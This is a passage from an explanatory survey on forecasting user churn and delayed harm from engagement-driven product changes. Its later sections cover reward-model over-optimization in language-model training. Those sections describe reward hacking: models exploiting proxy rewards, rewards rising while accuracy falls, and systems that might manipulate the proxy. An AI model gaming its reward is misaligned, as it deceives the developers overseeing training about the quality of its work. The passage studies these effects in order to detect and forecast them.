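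Sensor Tower's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal with US Department of War* (2026) reports a similar jump for ChatGPT, whose US uninstalls rose by 295% in one day on 28 February 2026, after news of the deal.

### Looking for a common cause

A company can check whether its users leave independently by comparing actual monthly totals with the totals its scores imply. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) describes a suitable model for hard disks, in which all disks of one type share a random multiplier each year and otherwise fail independently. If $m$ is the expected number of failures and $1/\kappa$ is the variance of the multiplier, then

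$$\text{variance of the total} = m + \frac{m^2}{\kappa}.$$

For a site that expects 20,000 departures a month, a multiplier that typically varies by 10% ($\kappa = 100$) would raise the standard deviation of monthly departures from about 140 to about 2,000. The company could infer from such excess variation that its users respond to common influences, but it could not predict when a new one would appear.

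Economists have tested this idea on bankruptcies, with disputed results. *Common Failings* (Das, Duffie and colleagues, 2007) examined US corporations from 1979 to 2004 and found some evidence that defaults clustered more than the companies' individual risk estimates implied. *Corporate bond defaults are consistent with conditional independence* used only risk estimates that lenders could have made at the time and modelled the pattern of defaults within each month. The data then no longer ruled out that defaults were independent after accounting for the known risk factors. Apparent clustering can therefore come from poor risk estimates as well as from a hidden common cause.

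Churn scores might also rise together before many users leave at once. If the average score rises from 2% to 3%, the company can check whether a small group has become much more likely to leave or nearly everyone has become slightly more likely to. A simultaneous rise among users with little else in common would suggest a common cause. To tell whether a product change was responsible, the company would need an experiment that withholds the change from some users. None of the churn studies above tested whether scores rise together before a mass exit.

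Calibration may also drift, with more users leaving than the scores predicted. But with a 30-day horizon, predictions made on 1 March cannot be fully checked until 31 March, so the check would confirm a sudden exodus only after it had happened. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) illustrates the same problem in lending. Its recalibration removed 64–93% of the error on later data, but only by using outcomes that a lender would not yet have known.

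The distribution of scores is available immediately. *A Time-Synchronous Prequential Evaluation Framework for Next-Week Student Disengagement Prediction* (2026) kept its models fixed and compared each week's scores with an earlier reference set. It treats a difference as a change in the scores, not as proof that students had new reasons to disengage. The study tried out this drift monitoring but did not test it as a warning of mass departures.

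McQuistion, Sharan and Zaheer (2026) tested more directly whether departures among the most engaged users can be predicted. Their paper, *Interpretable Social Network Churn Prediction via Ergodic Markov Chains*, studied Microsoft Engage, where each client organisation has a separate social network. They classified users each month as creators (who start discussions), repliers, reactors or inactive. From six months of records, they estimated a matrix $P$ of the chances of moving between roles from one month to the next. If $\pi$ is the current mix of roles, the projected mix six months later is $\pi P^6$.

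The researchers then gave each role a value based on the activity it generates. They compared the network's current value $\sigma$ with its projected value $\sigma^*$ using the ratio

$$R = \frac{\ln(1+\sigma^*)}{\ln(1+\sigma)}.$$

For example, a network whose value would fall from 10 to 3 has a ratio of 0.58, close to the median of 0.55. If its value would instead fall to 1, the ratio is 0.29.

In each test period, about 4.8% of roughly 11,800 networks collapsed, meaning they fell below 100 monthly users or lost more than 90% of their monthly users within five months. The ratio predicted collapse with an average AUC of 0.917, and it was already lower eight months earlier in networks that later collapsed. Flagging the riskiest 10% of networks caught 52% of the collapses, but about three in four flagged networks would not have collapsed.

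Some of these collapses were minor, since a network with 101 users had to lose only two of them to count as collapsed. But the AUC was even higher, at 0.971, among networks with at least 1,000 users, which had to lose about 90% of their users.

It is less clear that warning signs come from the most engaged users. When McQuistion and colleagues gave all active roles the same value, the AUC fell only from 0.953 to 0.949 in the networks with the most complete data. It is also harder to predict whether an individual loyal user will leave. In the *Blade & Soul* data, F1 scores were 0.60–0.72 for all players but 0.39–0.53 for loyal ones, who seldom left or did so for reasons outside the game.

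The projection also assumes that people will keep changing roles at the same rates as in the previous six months, so it would miss a sudden shock.

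## Harm to users that builds up while engagement rises

A product change can raise engagement in its first week and still drive users away over the following year. Extra notifications bring people back today, but some of those people later mute the app or delete it. Extra advertisements earn money until people learn to ignore them. Researchers call this delayed response "user learning". The company knows what it changed and when, which it may not know with a sudden shock, so an experiment can in principle measure the harm while it is still small.

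Suppose a company changes its feed. Visits per user rise by 3% at once, but monthly churn rises from 2.0% to 2.3%. Of the people who used the service at launch, a share $0.98^t$ would have remained after $t$ months with the old feed, and $0.977^t$ remain with the new one. Their total visits fall below the old path when

$$1.03 \times 0.977^t = 0.98^t, \quad \text{so} \quad t = \frac{\ln 1.03}{\ln(0.98/0.977)} \approx 9.6 \text{ months}.$$

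| Compared with the old feed | Launch | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits per remaining user | +3.0% | +3.0% | +3.0% | +3.0% | +3.0% |
| Total visits | +3.0% | +2.1% | +1.1% | −0.7% | −4.3% |

The later losses cancel out the early gains after about 22 months. New users change the timing only a little. If sign-ups would have kept the old service at a constant size, total visits fall below the old service's level after about 11 months and eventually settle about 10% below it.

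Visits per active user never reveal the problem, because people who leave drop out of the average. A short test may miss it too. In a two-week test with 10,000 users in each group, about 101 people would leave the old version and 116 the new one, a difference that chance could easily produce. With 100,000 users in each group, the difference would be hard to attribute to chance, but the company would see it only if it could recognize departures on the day they happened. If it counts users as churned only after 30 days of inactivity, the test would end before anyone who left during it was counted.

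### Learning to ignore advertisements

Google's search advertising team studied "ads blindness", in which people become less likely to click on ads, and its opposite, "sightedness". Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain why an ordinary experiment has trouble measuring these changes. If one group sees more ads than another, their clicks differ from the first day, before anyone has learned to click more or less. This immediate effect also varies with the season and with other updates to the system, and the variation can be larger than the effect of learning. The team found it basically impossible to correct for this variation with a statistical model, so it changed the design of the experiment.

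The team showed one group the old version and the other the new one for several months, then showed both groups the same version. Any remaining difference had to come from their earlier experience. For example, if one group then clicked on 10.0% of ads and the other on 9.7% of the same ads, the earlier treatment would have made the second group 3% less likely to click.

This method gives no result until the treatment ends. To track learning during the treatment, the team added another group that also saw the new version. They picked its members at random each day from a large pool of people who almost always saw the old version. Both groups saw the same ads on any given day, but only the original treatment group had a long history with the new version. The difference between the groups measured how much users had learned by that day.

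The team tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of ads in this way. In each case, people's tendency to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve, and one learning rate fitted all ten:

$$L(t) = L_\infty\,(1 - e^{-rt}),$$

where $L(t)$ is the learned change after time $t$, $L_\infty$ is its final size and $r$ is the learning rate. If half of the change takes a month to appear, only about 28% of it has appeared after two weeks. That half-life is realistic for some products. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, summarize a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, who put the half-life of ranking changes' effects on daily users of social media at around a month. A company that already knows the learning rate can use the start of the curve as a leading indicator, by dividing the two-week effect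 by 0.28.

In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and colleagues (2015) report that Google users learned to click ads less (blindness) or more (sightedness) depending on how relevant their earlier ads had been and how good the pages behind them were. Google identified users by cookies, small browser files that people can delete. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) warns that such deletions move people between groups at random and bias estimates of learning. Hohnhold's team considered whether some peculiarity of long-lived cookies might explain their results, but thought this unlikely because the quality of the ads predicted the results. Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and the team reports that both users and the business benefited.

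### Twenty-one months of ads on Pandora

The internet radio service Pandora ran a longer experiment on almost 35 million listeners from June 2014 to April 2016. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes nine groups, each with 1% of listeners. Pandora scheduled three, four or six ad breaks per hour for these groups, with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads per break. A control group of 10% kept the usual four breaks of 1.5 ads. Pandora did not always have a suitable ad to play, and it changed only its mobile apps, so the groups' actual averages ranged from 2.7 to 5.0 ads per hour.

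The effect grew for about a year and mostly levelled off after 12 to 15 months. By the end, the group with the most ads had 2% fewer weekly listeners than the control group, and the group with the fewest had 1% more. Each additional ad per hour reduced listening time in the final month by 2.1%. Goli and colleagues calculate that an experiment lasting a month or two could have underestimated the long-run effect by a factor of three.

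Only 18% of the lost listening came from people listening less on the days they used Pandora. Another 42% came from people listening on fewer days, and 40% from people who did not listen at all in the final month. A manager who watched only the length of listening sessions would have missed most of the harm.

More ads also persuaded some people to pay for the ad-free version. One extra ad per hour raised the share of subscribers by 0.14 percentage points, but the share of people who had stopped listening rose by 0.34 points. Subscriptions and listening may also respond at different speeds. In a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users (Goli, Reiley and Zhang, 2024, *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*), subscriptions stabilized in under six months, while listening took more than a year. A company that judged a new ad load after six months would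 therefore see nearly all of the gain in subscriptions but only part of the loss in listening.

In Pandora's experiment, listening time fell almost linearly as the number of ads rose, with no sudden collapse at any level tested. Ten ads per hour, which the experiment did not cover, might have had a different effect.

Goli and colleagues also tested whether Pandora could have learned the same thing from its ordinary records. In data from the 18 million people in the control group, a simple comparison suggested that each extra ad per hour cut listening by 3.5%, compared with 2.1% in the experiment. More elaborate statistical methods gave 6.3% and 11.5%. One likely reason for the overestimates is that advertisers limited how often the same person could hear an ad. Heavy listeners ran out of ads, so heavy listening caused a low ad load and made ads look more harmful than they were.

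Other services have had different results. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, a search engine showed fewer prominent ads to half of its nearly 3 million users for two months in 2017. Goli and colleagues report that people used the search engine more when ads were more prominent, perhaps because the ads contained useful information. By contrast, *Empirical Evaluation Of Cost Of Annoying Ads* examined three natural experiments involving 10 million people and found that they avoided Yahoo after seeing intrusive ads on its front page. Both results fit Google's finding that ad quality matters as well as quantity.

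### Notifications and feed ranking

Sigerson and colleagues recount that Facebook once filtered out less relevant notifications for a group of users and followed the results for more than a year. Time spent fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group. Meta (2022) describes a similar change on Instagram. The company began to choose notifications by how much they would change a person's behaviour, instead of how likely the person was to click. It sent substantially fewer notifications and saw no decline in engagement.

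*Should I send this notification?* (2022) reports a live test in which sending fewer notifications came with a higher open rate and more daily users. The open rate is weak evidence, since a company can raise it by dropping the notifications people were least likely to open. More notifications can also have a lasting benefit. When Pinterest tested badges, the markers on an app's icon that signal something new, the increase in daily users shrank from 7% to 2.5% over time but did not disappear.

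For feed ranking, the clearest evidence of delayed harm comes from a Facebook holdout. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes how Facebook switched off some of the rules that demote low-quality posts for a random group of users, so that it could compare long-run outcomes. The rules against click-bait and against sites built to show ads mattered most. After one month, the group saw about 0.4% more posts and was more active by most measures. After two years, it was less active than everyone else.

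Bing deliberately made search results less relevant for some users. These users put more effort into refining their searches, which an analyst could mistake for engagement, but they gradually came back less often. YouTube saw the reverse when it ranked "trashy" videos lower. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and risen above that of a holdout group.

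These cases do not show that ranking by engagement drives people away. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, the time those users spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over the next three months. However, the normal feeds also used quality rules, so the experiment did not test ranking by engagement alone.

Sigerson and colleagues conclude that short-run and long-run effects rarely point in opposite directions. Netflix would have made the same decision after two weeks as after two months in 95% of 200 tests. But two months would have been too short at Pandora. Companies also usually stop tests that look very bad early on, so the tests that run long are not a fair sample.

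Harm can also accumulate from changes that are each too small to notice. Suppose 20 changes each add 0.015 percentage points to monthly churn, together producing the rise from 2.0% to 2.3% in the example above. A company would need about 14 million users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting one of these changes within a month. If it withheld all 20 changes from a holdout group, about 37,000 users in each group would be enough to detect their combined effect.

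Engineers must maintain the old version for a holdout, and the people who use it miss real improvements. Holdouts can also understate the harm on a social network. If a change drives people away and their friends follow, as probably happened on iWiW, some of those friends will be in the holdout. Both groups then shrink, which makes the difference between them too small.

### Quitting at peak engagement

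Pandora lost listeners gradually, but a person's use of a service could also climb steadily and then stop altogether. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain this with a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest who empties the bowl may want more chips, or may wish the host would take the bowl away. A host who sees only how much the guest has eaten can't tell which.

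Their model divides a user into an impulsive side and a reflective side. Each post appeals to the impulsive side with probability $p$, which the researchers call moreishness, and the user then goes on to the next post without thinking. Otherwise, the reflective side decides whether to stay. It gets an average value of $\bar{v}$ from each post until it has had enough, and after each post it wants to continue with probability $q$. Each post takes time away from whatever else the user could be doing, which has value $W$.

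A session therefore begins with the posts that the user really wants, $1/(1-q)$ of them on average. After that, impulse alone keeps the user scrolling for another $p/(1-p)$ posts, which bring no value but still take time. The expected number of posts $T$ and the expected net value $S$ are

$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{\bar{v} - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

The reflective side also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and refuses if $S$ is negative. With $\bar{v} = 3$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, the model gives:

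| Moreishness $p$ | Posts per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1/2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2/3 | 4 | 2 |
| 3/4 | 5 | 1 |
| 4/5 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 4/5 | 0 | 0 (stays away) |

Engagement peaks exactly where a visit has become worthless to the user. If the company makes the feed any more compulsive, the user quits "cold turkey". The user could also quit without any change to the feed. At $p = 3/4$, this happens if the user's alternatives become more than 20% better, for instance because a rival app improves.

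Session data cannot show how close this point is. The user at $p = 4/5$ and $q = 1/2$ views six posts per session on average, and so does a user on another service where the two numbers are swapped. Their session lengths also follow the same distribution, because each session's length is the sum of a wanted part and an unwanted part, and only the order differs. But the first user gets a net value of 0 and is about to quit, while the second gets 9 and has good reason to return.

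Past experience can also mislead. More compulsive posts may also be more enjoyable, so suppose that $\bar{v}$ equals $3 + 2p$ in the first service. Net value then rises from 4 to 5 as $p$ grows from 0 to 0.5, and falls to zero at about 0.88, while sessions keep getting longer. A company that checked early on would have found that longer sessions meant happier users.

The company needs evidence from outside the session to tell the two services apart. It could ask people how long they had wanted to stay. The user about to quit would have wanted two of the six posts, while the contented user would have wanted five. Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest prompting users to take a break. If many leave right after the prompt, impulse was probably keeping them there.

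Longer sessions combined with fewer visitors are also a warning sign, because people with the best alternatives quit first. Since people's alternatives differ, abrupt exits by individuals can add up to a gradual decline, unless many people reach their limits at the same time. The model is theoretical and assumes that people can predict what they will get from a visit. In practice they may take months to work this out, which would delay their exit.

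### Predicting a year from a week

Companies rarely wait a year before deciding whether to keep a change. They can instead use a surrogate index, which Susan Athey and other economists developed to predict a long-term outcome from several short-term measures. As Sigerson and colleagues describe it, an analyst first uses old records to estimate how first-week clicks, comments and return visits relate to an outcome such as use of the service six months later. The analyst then applies the resulting formula to both groups in a new experiment. The difference between the two groups' average predictions is the estimated long-term effect.

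This works only if the change affects the outcome entirely through the measures in the index. The relationship in the old records must also be one of cause and effect, and it must still hold for the new change. If $\Delta s$ is the change in a short-term measure, $\beta$ is its effect on the long-term outcome and $\delta$ is any effect by another path, then

$$\text{long-run effect} = \beta\,\Delta s + \delta,$$

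and the index leaves out $\delta$. Take the feed change from the start of this section, and suppose that in old records 1% more visits went with 0.5% more users a year later. The 3% rise in visits would lead the index to predict 1.5% more users. In fact, the higher churn would leave 3.6% fewer, so $\delta$ is −5.1 percentage points. Running the test on more people would only make the wrong prediction look more precise.

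$\beta$ can also be wrong, because people with more free time visit more often this week and are more likely to be around in six months, even if the extra visits do nothing to keep them. One workshop participant described how a company could create a new proxy failure by acting on this kind of correlation. If activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, a team can send everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 then rises, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60 as it did in the old records.

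Surrogates can work well for routine decisions. Two organisations at the workshop reported that experiments' effects on their indices correlated closely with the effects on long-term outcomes. Participants also found it hard to outperform a much simpler surrogate, the short-run value of the outcome itself. The risk is greatest for unusual changes, where old records are least informative. Google's team reduced this risk by predicting ads blindness from ad quality, which its experiments had identified as the cause. A company can discover which causal paths its index misses only by running some experiments long enough.

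### Variety and satisfaction as early signs

Some kinds of engagement predict later use better than others. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) examined what preceded a lasting increase in use among people who had been light users of a recommendation service. Saving items and engaging deeply with varied content were associated with later use, even after adjusting for how many items people had seen. The same adjustment turned the association from positive to negative for several shallower signals. Those associations had been positive mainly because people who see more items also do more of everything.

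This result concerns people becoming more active, so it does not establish that variety falls before people leave. Experimental evidence from YouTube comes closer to showing that variety matters. When YouTube diversified its home page recommendations, more people watched at least one video a day, and Sigerson and colleagues report that the effect grew during the experiment, which lasted more than four months. Instagram now applies a related idea to notifications, using a system that penalizes those too similar to ones it recently sent (Meta, 2025).

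Satisfaction surveys measure something closer to the target, but small changes are hard to detect. Suppose 30% of users give a service the top rating and a harmful change reduces this by half a percentage point. A company would need about 130,000 answers in each group of an experiment for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Facebook document that called such measures "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". Even major changes to Facebook's ranking produced results that were barely significant or not significant at all.

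Answers to narrower survey questions tend to change more clearly when platforms change their ranking. For example, ranking changes often affect whether people say they have recently experienced bullying or seen misleading posts. Companies also ask whether a particular post was worth the reader's time, then train models to predict the answers for posts that nobody rated. One platform reported a correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, and the wording of a question can change the results. Several platforms nevertheless found that the predictions from at least one of their models correlated with long-term retention.

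## When training reward and real quality drift apart

Developers of language models also train models to predict ratings that nobody has given. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and a reward model learns to give each answer a score $r$ that fits their choices. In the usual method, the chance that people prefer answer $i$ to answer $j$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}},$$

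so they should choose an answer that is one point ahead 73% of the time.

Developers then use the score as a proxy for quality, mainly in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the user gets the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that a high score usually reflects real quality early in training. Strong optimization then pushes the model towards kinds of answers that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial features can dominate the score. This usually leads to over-optimization, and RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* notes that the training run appears to be going well while it happens.

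### Two fitted curves

Measuring this decline with human ratings would have been expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large "gold" reward model instead and treated its score as true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models trained on those labels served as proxies.

One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The proxy picked "A sponge" from 10 samples, but with 100 samples it picked an answer about a tornado. The proxy scored the tornado at 0.90 and the sponge at 0.23, while the gold model scored them at −0.34 and 0.48.

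The researchers measured the amount of optimization by KL divergence. If the starting model gives answer $x$ the probability $Q(x)$ and the optimized system gives it $P(x)$, then

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

This is zero when nothing has changed, and for best-of-$n$ it is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and the starting quality set to zero, the gold scores followed one curve for best-of-$n$ and another for reinforcement learning:

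$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The coefficient $a$ describes the initial improvement and $b$ describes how strongly further optimization works against it. Both depend on the method and the reward model. At the peak the slope is zero, which gives

$$a - 2bd = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; d = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad a - b\log d - b = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; d = e^{a/b - 1}.$$

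If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$ in best-of-$n$, quality peaks at $d = 2$, which is a KL of 4, or roughly the best of 150 samples. Quality declines slowly at first, and the best of 1,000 samples still has 95% of the peak gain. In reinforcement learning, the $d$ at which quality peaks depends exponentially on $a/b$, so small differences matter more. Starting from the same values, a 10% larger $b$ would lower that $d$ by 30%, compared with 9% in best-of-$n$.

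Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in quality mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length when it no longer helps. Random errors in the scores can't explain the decline alone. If quality and error were independent and both followed bell curves, expected quality would always rise with the score, though more slowly. With equal variances, it would rise half as much as the score.

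### Forecasting the peak from early data

The coefficient $b$ has little effect on quality early on. At $d = 0.5$ in the best-of-$n$ example, $ad$ is 0.50 and $bd^2$ is only 0.06.

Suppose a developer measures quality at ten evenly spaced values of $d$ up to 1, halfway to the peak, with 400 ratings at each. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, each average has a standard error of 0.05. Fitting the curve to these averages gives $b$ a standard error of 0.13, half its true value. If the estimate of $b$ is off by one standard error, the predicted peak could be as early as the best of 22 samples or as late as the best of 1.6 million. Spreading the ten measurements all the way to the peak would cut the standard error of $b$ to 0.03, but the forecast would then come too late to warn of the peak.

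Earlier runs can help estimate where the peak will fall. Gao and colleagues found that the coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, and that in reinforcement learning $a$ hardly changed. In the example, a developer who already knew $a$ could narrow the range for the peak to between 63 and about 500 samples.

The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. But a curve that has already started to bend is much easier to extend than one that is still rising. The researchers also warn that their formulas may break down for systems capable enough to actively manipulate the proxy.

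The position of the peak also depends on how much preference data the reward model learned from. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain in quality grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. In their simplified theory, the optimal KL is about $\log(pM)$, where $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If $p$ were 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would only roughly double that KL, from 6.4 to 12.6. The exact formula remains uncertain, because a fit using $\log M$ without the square root was almost as good in their main test, with an $R^2$ of 0.990 compared with 0.992.

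### Other shapes

Some methods train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits results from these methods. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to reference answers. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

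*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) shows that quality does not only rise and then fall. It can also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then recover. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, average quality in best-of-$n$ has at most one turning point. If this holds, more samples will not reverse a real decline that follows a rise, so the developer should use fewer. A decline from the start may still reverse, and a steady rise does not show whether a peak is coming.

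A reward model can be accurate on nearly all answers and still cause this decline. In one of Khalaf and colleagues' tests, the proxy matched true quality except among the top-scoring 5% of 60,000 answers, where higher scores meant lower quality. With about 50 or more samples, a method that relied less on the highest scores achieved about 10% better average quality than ordinary best-of-$n$.

### The correlation between reward and quality

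That gentler method, soft best-of-$n$, chooses high-scoring answers more often than others, and a setting $\lambda$ controls how strongly it favours them. Khalaf and colleagues show that the rate at which average quality changes as $\lambda$ increases equals the covariance between true quality and the proxy's ranking of the answers. This covariance is positive before quality peaks, zero at the peak and negative after it. A developer has to measure it on the answers the system currently returns, not on the original data.

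The slope of a line fitted to quality against score gives an earlier warning than the correlation coefficient. To see why, suppose that scores start out with a bell-shaped distribution and a standard deviation of 1, and that the quality of an answer with score $r$ is $r/\sqrt{2} - r^2/8$. If optimization multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, average quality follows the best-of-$n$ curve with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$:

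| $d$ | KL | Gain in quality | Slope | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.89 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| 1.8 | 3.24 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 0.94 | −0.18 | −0.71 |

Halfway to the peak, the slope has halved while the correlation is still 0.89. Because the slope falls in a straight line in this example, the developer could also extend the line to forecast the peak. Suppose the developer collects 400 ratings at $d = 0$ and 400 at $d = 1$, with a standard deviation of 1 around the fitted lines. The forecast would then be $d = 2.0$ with a standard error of about 0.3. This is more precise than the forecast from average quality because answers at a single stage of training cover a wide range of scores. In a real run, the slope may not fall in a straight line, and it would give no warning if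 the model jumped to a new exploit.

### KL divergence as a gauge

Ratings cost money, but a developer can calculate or estimate KL without them. Across similar runs, KL is a rough measure of how far optimization has moved the model. When Gao and colleagues optimized language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model, quality peaked at almost the same KL for both. A developer could therefore stop the next similar run near the KL where quality peaked in earlier ones.

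The same KL limit would not suit another method, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-$n$ to reach a similar improvement. A model can also change its wording in ways that raise KL without affecting either the reward or quality. Wahi points out that an exploit may also be so close to the model's original behaviour that a small change is enough to favour it.

Developers often subtract a penalty proportional to KL from the reward during training. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. The model stayed closer to its starting point, but quality at a given KL did not measurably improve.

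### When KL stays small

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) describe a case in which limiting KL gives no protection. They write the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of very large errors falls more slowly than any exponential curve. They prove that when the error is heavy-tailed, optimization can raise the average proxy reward by any amount with arbitrarily little KL.

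For example, suppose that the error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. If optimization raises the probability of such answers to $10/t$, it adds at least about 10 points to the average reward:

| Error larger than | Original probability | New probability | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 0.020 |
| 100,000 | 1 in a quadrillion | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0024 |

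If the rewards followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, gaining 10 points would take a KL of 50.

In the last row of the table, 9,999 of every 10,000 answers come from essentially the same distribution as before, so average quality stays close to its starting level instead of improving as intended. The proof shows that such a policy (the rule by which a model chooses its outputs) exists, but not that training would find it or that quality would fall below its starting level. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a KL penalty would more likely let both reward and KL grow.

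In tests of two open reward models, the scores were mostly consistent with light tails rather than heavy ones. A search for extreme cases found text with an unusually high score, but the language model was extremely unlikely to write it. Using that text for 1% of answers would produce a KL divergence of about 13 from the original model and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

Light-tailed errors keep quality high only if they are also unrelated to quality. In another example from the paper, only answers of middling quality have errors. The highest scores then go to middling answers with large errors, and strong selection brings average quality back to its starting level. A similar link between errors and quality may explain why Gao and colleagues saw quality decline even though reward models appear to have light tails.

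A developer could look for heavy-tailed errors by comparing the mean and median reward, since a few extreme answers would raise the mean but hardly move the median. This comparison could still miss the problem for a while if extreme answers are rare. If one answer in 10,000 were extreme, about 90% of batches of 1,000 answers would contain none, and the mean would spike in the rest.

### Signals inside the models

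A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers before scoring it. The Cluster Separation Index uses these numbers to detect outliers. It groups the optimized model's answers, measures the distance from each group's centre to the starting model's nearest answer, and adds up these distances, giving larger groups more weight.

The index can be computed without ratings, but a large distance does not necessarily mean lower quality. A model that had learned to write unusually good answers could also produce a group of answers far from the ordinary ones, and an exploit that produced answers close to ordinary ones might leave the index low. A fair test would therefore include runs in which quality kept improving.

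Signals could also come from the hidden states of the language model being trained, which are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared these states for pairs of answers. Two answers with the same human preference label had more similar states than two with different labels, and the difference was larger in deeper layers. Answers with similar states also tended to get similar reward scores.

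Huang and colleagues fed the states into the reward model and kept updating part of it during training, which raised the language model's win rate on a standard dialogue test by 5.2–8.0%. The states therefore contain useful information about what people prefer, but they can serve as an early warning only if they change recognizably before quality falls. Because they are closely linked to the reward score, they may also share its errors.

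### When the reward itself collapses

In some runs the reward falls as well, so the developer can see that something has gone wrong but may not have seen it coming. One quantity to watch is policy entropy, which measures how varied the model's choices are. If the possible next words have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

Four equally likely words give an entropy of 1.39. If one word has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, the entropy is 0.17.

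Reinforcement learning tends to lower entropy because it makes successful choices more likely, so the model repeats them and is rewarded again. Some decline is desirable, since a model that has learned the right answer should give it consistently. It becomes a problem when variety disappears before the model has learned the task. Many training methods compare several attempts at the same prompt and reinforce those that did better than the others. If all the attempts are identical and get the same reward, the model learns nothing from the comparison. Huang and colleagues observed a milder version of this late in training, when answers to the same prompt became so alike that their reward scores were almost equal.

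*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes such problems in small training runs on one or a few GPUs. One run trained a search agent, which looks up information over several turns before it answers. The agent's entropy collapsed at step 30. In the next two versions, entropy grew out of control instead, so an entropy alarm would need an upper limit as well as a lower one.

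An agent's behaviour might also change before its reward does, and Verma titles one chapter "Strategy Collapse Comes First". If so, the number of turns per episode (one attempt at a task) could be an early sign. For instance, an agent that had begun to repeat its searches would take more turns, perhaps before its answers got worse.

A developer would have to test this possible signal on many runs. Even if the number of turns spiked before five out of five collapses, the signal might still catch only 55% of collapses overall. The number of turns could also spike in healthy runs, since harder questions may require more searches.

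Accuracy still has to be checked separately because the reward does not always fall when accuracy does. In another of Verma's examples, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy declined. These checks also need enough samples. Verma found that the ranking from a 36-sample test changed when the test grew to 500 samples. At an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 36 samples and 2 with 500.

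Truong and Truong (2025), in *Entropy Collapse*, argue that for a broad class of systems, entropy collapses abruptly and its statistics give no advance warning. Their main model has $N$ possible outputs, whose probabilities change at each step according to

$$P_{t+1}(s) = (1-\beta)\,\frac{P_t(s)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{s'} P_t(s')^{\alpha}} + \frac{\beta}{N}.$$

When $\alpha$ is above 1, the first term makes common outputs more common. The second term adds variety by giving every output a small equal share. When $\alpha$ exceeds $1/(1-\beta)$, the state in which all outputs are equally likely becomes unstable. With 50 outputs and $\beta = 0.003$, entropy then drops from 3.91 to 1.18.

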